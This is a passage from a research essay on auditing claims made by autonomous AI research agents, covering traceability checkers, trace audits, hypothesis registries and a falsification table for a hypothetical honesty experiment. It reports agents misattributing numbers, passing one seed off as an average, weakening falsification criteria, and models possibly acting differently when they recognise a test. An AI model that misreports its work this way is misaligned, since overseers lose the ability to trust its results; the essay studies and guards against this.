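ARIS stops when the reviewer gives at least 6 out of 10 and has no critical complaints left, or after four rounds. This limits the cost, but a reviewer's satisfaction doesn't measure how well the work tested the claim. POPPER's rule is better because it limits the rate of false positives. The same arithmetic could limit false refutations to 5% if the refuter took the AAR's claim as the null hypothesis and rejected it only when the product of the e-values reached 20. The claim would have to be specific enough to test, such as "the model states its belief at least 3 points more often than before".

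If the product never reaches the threshold, the refuter still needs a rule for when to stop. A sensible one is to list the rival explanations at the start, in order of plausibility, and stop when each has faced a test that would probably have exposed it if it were true, or when the budget runs out. The claim has then survived only the rivals that were tested, and the rest remain untested steps.

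## Report formats that show which steps were not tested

A trace records every test someone ran, but it doesn't show which tests are missing. In the honesty example, a reader could go through the AAR's whole trace, find nothing wrong with any training run, score or saved answer, and still not notice that nobody counted the answers that state a belief.

Readers need a list of what the conclusion requires to see which steps were not tested, and that list has to come from the conclusion. A report that lists only the tests in the trace will always look complete. The agent's checker in *Into the Unknown* had the same flaw because it took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it could not detect experiments missing from that script.

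### Three properties of a claim

When someone calls a claim "verified", they may mean any of three things:

- *Traceable*: the number in the report comes from the run that the report describes.
- *Sound*: the experiment was a proper one. The code matched the method, the baseline was fair, and the standard error covered the right kinds of chance.
- *Refutable by the test*: the experiment would probably have given a worse result if the claim were false.

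In the honesty example, the score of 64 is traceable if it appears in the log of the run with the new data. The experiment is sound if the AAR trained a model on the old mix for just as long and used enough seeds. If both conditions hold, the claim that the score rose has all three properties, but the claim that the model became more honest lacks the third, because a more evasive model would also have scored 64.

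A severe test can also produce a result that isn't traceable or sound. Suppose the AAR does count the stated beliefs, which is a severe test for distinguishing candour from evasion, and reports that they rose to 44%. If the 44% came from a different data mix, the number isn't traceable. If a bug counted refusals as beliefs, the experiment wasn't sound.

Most of the evidence is about traceability because programs can do much of the checking, but they need the records to do it. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that 83% of 24 AI research systems had released code, but only 38% had released seeds or traces.

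### Real numbers from the wrong run

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues re-examined the papers that nine agents wrote for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 were traceable and 53 were not.

Of those 53 numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six were not in the files, though an agent may have computed them without saving them. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

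Some agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the baseline's score as the new method's. One reported multiplier, 1.57, matched only the duration of a step in the logs. Other agents reported a single seed's result as the average over several seeds, which would make a lucky run look like a stable result if an AAR did it.

A simple search of the files for the reported value accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. The researchers therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It also tries ten slightly wrong values (from 0.4573 to 0.4593 for 0.4583) and certifies the number only if the reported value matches better than all ten. Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable according to the human labels.

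The checker certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, though. Of the numbers it did not certify, an estimated 57% were traceable in one sample and 72% in the other, so a reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would be wrong more often than right. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven.

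These rates come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and both people who labelled the numbers belonged to the research team. The suggested remedy still seems sensible. A program should copy numbers from the result files into the report, so that the agent never retypes them. This would help only with traceability because, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, a certified number can still come from a flawed experiment.

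### Evidence that is hard to find

A trace can contain the evidence against a false claim and still be of little use to an auditor. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared traces from three systems that had each built a classifier for variable stars from the same data. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a limitation, or describing a validation step that never took place. An auditor then had to use the trace to identify the false claims. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of claims.

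DiscoveryAgent, their own system, saves its state after every query and sorts these checkpoints by research round. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 when auditing DiscoveryAgent's trace. It scored lower on the traces of the other two systems, Kosmos and a coding agent running in a loop, and weaker auditors' scores dropped more on those traces.

When the auditors had no trace, their F1 scores were 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.14 for Kosmos's and 0.32 for the coding agent's. Half the claims were false, so flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, and the auditors must have missed most of the false ones. Luo and colleagues' auditor also did poorly when it had only the paper.

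The errors that GPT-5.6 Sol missed suggest that it missed them partly because the evidence was scattered. In the Kosmos report, one corrupted claim gave the coverage of a type of observation as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the trace, but it was spread across separate experiments.

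The three systems did different research and made different claims, so tidiness may not explain the whole difference, though DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after an adjustment for how hard each corruption was to detect. A cleaner test would give some auditors a tidy trace and others the same trace with its files scattered.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to review a paper with 36 planted errors. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The four who also had the checkpoints and an audit agent found an average of 3.5, still less than a tenth of the total. But the first group was not allowed to use AI tools, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the better record and how much from the AI that read it.

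Every corruption in the automated test conflicted with the trace. None of the tests used a report that was accurate but left out a necessary experiment.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, check more than numbers. They built a research system called XCIENTIST and audited three links in its work and that of three other systems:

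- from a published source to the idea it is supposed to justify
- from the idea to the code that actually ran
- from the experiment to the conclusion

The second link failed in an early version of one XCIENTIST project. The agents were meant to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the code replaced the model instead, so a score for that code would not show whether adding the correction helps.

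The audit classed each link as supported, mismatched or unverifiable, meaning the available records don't settle the matter. The table totals the results from three projects. The last column gives the number of unverifiable links that a later, more thorough search found to be supported.

| System | Links checked | Supported | Mismatched | Unverifiable | Later supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
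| XCIENTIST | 362 | 333 | 3 | 26 | 22 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 54 | 1 | 56 | 39 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 40 | 6 | 65 | 46 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 64 | 7 | 51 | 28 |

The audit's main measure is the share of links that were mismatched or unverifiable. XCIENTIST had the lowest share for every link in every project, between 3.6% and 16.7%. Most of its lead comes from better records, since the audit confirmed few mismatches in any system.

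In the later search, GPT-6 Astra re-examined all 198 unverifiable links with web access. It found 135 supported and 35 mismatched, and could not resolve the other 28. People also reviewed 20 of the audit's decisions and agreed with 14. They changed the other six, five of them from "unverifiable" to "supported" after recovering a log or a set of results. The "unverifiable" label therefore depends partly on how hard the auditor looks. Like a failure to trace a number, it does not prove an error, but 35 mismatches among 198 links are too many to ignore.

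Wang and colleagues audited the claims each system made, and these claims differed in content from one system to another. One of the systems was their own. They also say the audit doesn't show which part of XCIENTIST made its claims easier to check.

XCIENTIST makes some missing tests visible by requiring the plan to contain exactly one ablation for each component listed for a method. A component without a valid ablation remains an open requirement, and the project can't receive full validation. In a project on memory for language models, the final system raised a question-answering score from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% fewer tokens, but ablations for some components were unavailable. The researchers therefore credited the gain to the system as a whole.

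For the honesty data, this rule would require ablating the admissions and the doubts separately. It would not require a test for evasion, because evasion is a rival explanation of the result, not a component of the method.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

A record can also be built around hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi describe such a system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The agent uses its normal research tools, but manages its hypotheses through a registry:

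1. It registers a hypothesis, along with a result that the hypothesis predicts and a *belief*, the probability it currently gives the hypothesis of being true. It must explain the starting belief.
2. It runs a test.
3. It attaches the result to the hypothesis as evidence, marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new belief. For a computed result, it must first certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Without this certificate, the result stays in the record but the belief can't change.
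4. It may declare the hypothesis supported only if the belief is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. A hypothesis that it can't test further becomes dormant, with a reason.
5. It may refine a hypothesis or merge several into a new one, but only if the old ones have a verdict or some evidence.

The agent can add to the log but never delete from it, so failed ideas that an ordinary report might omit remain visible. In one project, the agent tried to explain which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors. It registered a textbook mechanism with a belief of 0.50, and the evidence lowered this to 0.14. Its belief in a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

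Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an agent that planned, acted and revised its plan. Each ran three times on GPT-5.5 with the same research tools. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update followed 78% of the steps that recorded evidence.

Part of this difference comes from how the comparison was set up. The protocol has a tool for stating a new belief, and each use that changed the belief counted as an update, whereas the planning agent had no such tool. The result shows that an agent will keep this kind of record when it has a tool for doing so, but not that the agent reached better conclusions.

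The registry exposed unfinished work. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached a result to any of them.

The beliefs are the agent's own estimates, and it also certifies its own evidence, but a reader can still check whether a change in belief makes sense. The agent's probability for one hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, so the odds rose from about 0.8 to 4.9. The agent in effect treated the two results together as about six times more probable if the hypothesis was true than if it was false, and a reader can judge whether the tests justify that ratio.

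Suppose the AAR raised its belief in candour from 0.50 to 0.85 after seeing the honesty score, which multiplies the odds by 5.7. But evasion predicts the same score, so the factor for candour against evasion should be 1, and the belief should have stayed at 0.50.

The protocol is weakest on the hypotheses an agent already favours. None of the hypotheses that started with a belief above 0.7 was overturned, and Takahara and Mizoguchi admit that the agent may not have tested them "severely enough". Those beliefs may also have been justified, because refined and merged hypotheses, which had the highest starting beliefs (0.70 and 0.81 on average), came from earlier hypotheses with evidence behind them. But a merged hypothesis that starts at 0.81 is over the 0.8 threshold before it has itself been tested. The registry has a field for the result that a hypothesis predicts, but none for the result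 that would refute it. The frozen mini-papers in the August 2026 alignment study had the same gap.

### A one-page report for the honesty example

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a format that includes refuting results. Each claim has a statement, a status, criteria for falsifying it, links to the evidence, and a list of the other claims it depends on. The table below adapts this format by adding the number of attempts and basing the status on how severe the test was.

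Suppose the AAR tried 20 data mixes and picked the one that scored 64. It then retrained the model on this mix and on the old one, with five new seeds each, and scored the resulting models on new questions. The gain shrank from 4 points to 3, with a standard error of 1. The AAR needs at least six steps to get from this result to its intended conclusion, that the new data made the model more honest by teaching it to state what it believes.

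A step is *tested* if the refuting result would probably have appeared had the step been false. It is *weakly tested* if it could easily have passed even if false, and *untested* if nothing in the work could have refuted it.

| Claim | Result that would refute it | Test run | Attempts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new mix beats the old one by more than 1 point | A gain of 1 point or less with new seeds and questions | Five new seeds per mix: gain of 3, standard error 1 | 1, after a search of 20 mixes | Tested |
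| The gain depends on the admissions of mistakes | No drop when ordinary text replaces them | Two single-seed ablations: drops of 0 and 3 | 2 | Weakly tested |
| What the admissions say matters, not their style | Neutral texts in the same style score just as high | None | 0 | Untested |
| The model states its belief more often under pressure | The share of answers that state a belief does not rise | None | 0 | Untested |
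| The gain does not depend on the model recognising a test | The gain shrinks without the signs of a test | Asked the model about 50 prompts: it called two of them tests | 1 | Weakly tested |
| The model has not just learned to write admissions | It admits a fault on behalf of an innocent company | None | 0 | Untested |

For the first claim, the severity is Φ((3 − 1) / 1), or about 0.98. The search of 20 mixes doesn't reduce it because the test was fresh.

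The attempts column matters more in the second row. If the AAR had reported only the ablation with a 3-point drop, the step would look better supported than it is. The two drops average 1.5 points. If that average has a standard error of 2, the severity for the claim "there is a drop" is only 0.77.

In the fifth row, the AAR asked the model a question when it should have run the experiment in the second column. A model may behave differently in a test without being able to say that it recognised one, so its answers would be only weak evidence against the claim.

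The conclusion depends on every row, and three rows are untested, so the AAR can write, "The new mix raises the honesty score by more than 1 point over the old mix. We have not tested whether the model states its beliefs more often." This is much less exciting than the original sentence, but another researcher can see at once what to do next.

The AAR should start with the fourth row, since it has saved the answers and only needs to count. If the count refutes the claim, the row should stay in the table with its result, or the next agent may well propose the same explanation again.

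### How the format could fail

An agent can set a falsification criterion that is too easy to pass. A sample record in *The Last Human-Written Paper* includes the claim that a language model converts papers into the new format "without information loss", but only an accuracy drop of more than 5% on questions about the papers would falsify it. A 4% drop would contradict the claim but still pass. The full claim also includes near-parity between the two versions, which fits the criterion better. Another claim in the sample is that notes on failed approaches produce the largest accuracy gap in the evaluation, but its criterion requires only a gap of at least 10 points, which the second-largest gap could also meet.

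A second reader can spot a refutation condition that is too weak, even without seeing the trace, by looking for an outcome that would make the claim false without meeting the condition. For the honesty claim, an AAR might write "the score falls below 60" as the condition, but a model that evades questions would easily score above that.

Language models can practise specifying decisive tests before they run any experiments. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) presents a benchmark that requires each research proposal to include a minimal controlled experiment and a measurement that decides the outcome. The idea comes from Registered Reports, in which researchers commit to confirming and disconfirming outcomes before they collect data. The benchmark covers only proposals, so an agent can still weaken its criteria when it writes the final report.

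Agents can also fill in the fields by rote. The system in *OmniScientist* (2026) uses a program to reject any plan with a blank falsification criterion, and it also requires a statement of what the data can't establish. Some rejections in its 36 main runs were for fields that an agent had left empty. A program like this catches empty fields but can't check whether a criterion is meaningful.

*From Prose to Properties* (2026) goes further with a tool called ARATest, which turns a written claim into a check that a computer can run on the evidence. This makes it harder to leave a claim vague, but the check may still be easy to pass. The tool keeps the original claim so a reviewer can see whether the check matches it.

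It would help if a program filled in the tests and attempts directly from the trace, so that the agent wrote only the claims and refuting results. A second reader with access to the trace could then look for missing material. The auditor that Siow and colleagues built has to check whether the agent's own doubts reached the report, and whether unfavourable or unfinished runs affected its conclusions. In the honesty example, these checks could reveal that the AAR left out an ablation with no drop, or a private note that the model "might just be hedging".

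The hardest failure to catch is a step the agent never thought of, because the trace contains no sign of it. The second reader should therefore list the necessary steps from the conclusion alone, before seeing the agent's table. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many steps both missed. If the agent lists six steps, the reader lists five, and four appear on both, they have found seven between them. The formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations from such overlaps gives 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5 steps in total. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but two copies of one model would tend to think of the same steps, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

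A second reader can sometimes find an untested step. In a DiscoveryAgent project on immune cells, the system reported that genes with a certain position in the regulatory network were unusually promising drug targets. Queen and colleagues later used audit agents to repeat the analysis and correct for how much was already known about each gene, a factor the original analysis had left out. After the correction, only the result for small-molecule drugs held up.

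Readers will also disagree about what counts as tested. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another AI judge regrade 30 of the agent-written papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. If two readers assigned each status separately, their disagreements would at least show which rows are doubtful.

None of these studies measured whether a table like the one above helps readers notice an untested step, or how often agents would fill it in properly. The closest evidence on missing tests comes from AblationBench, where the best model found fewer than half of the ablations in the answer key, but most of those test components rather than rival explanations.

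An experiment could settle much of this by comparing how well readers notice missing steps in prose and in the table. Researchers would collect accurate agent reports that each lack a known step and mix them with complete reports. Some readers would get the usual prose and others the table, with the row for any missing step deleted. The researchers would count how often each group names the missing step, and how often it asks for an unnecessary test when the report is complete. Without the second count, a reader who always asked for more experiments would get a perfect score.
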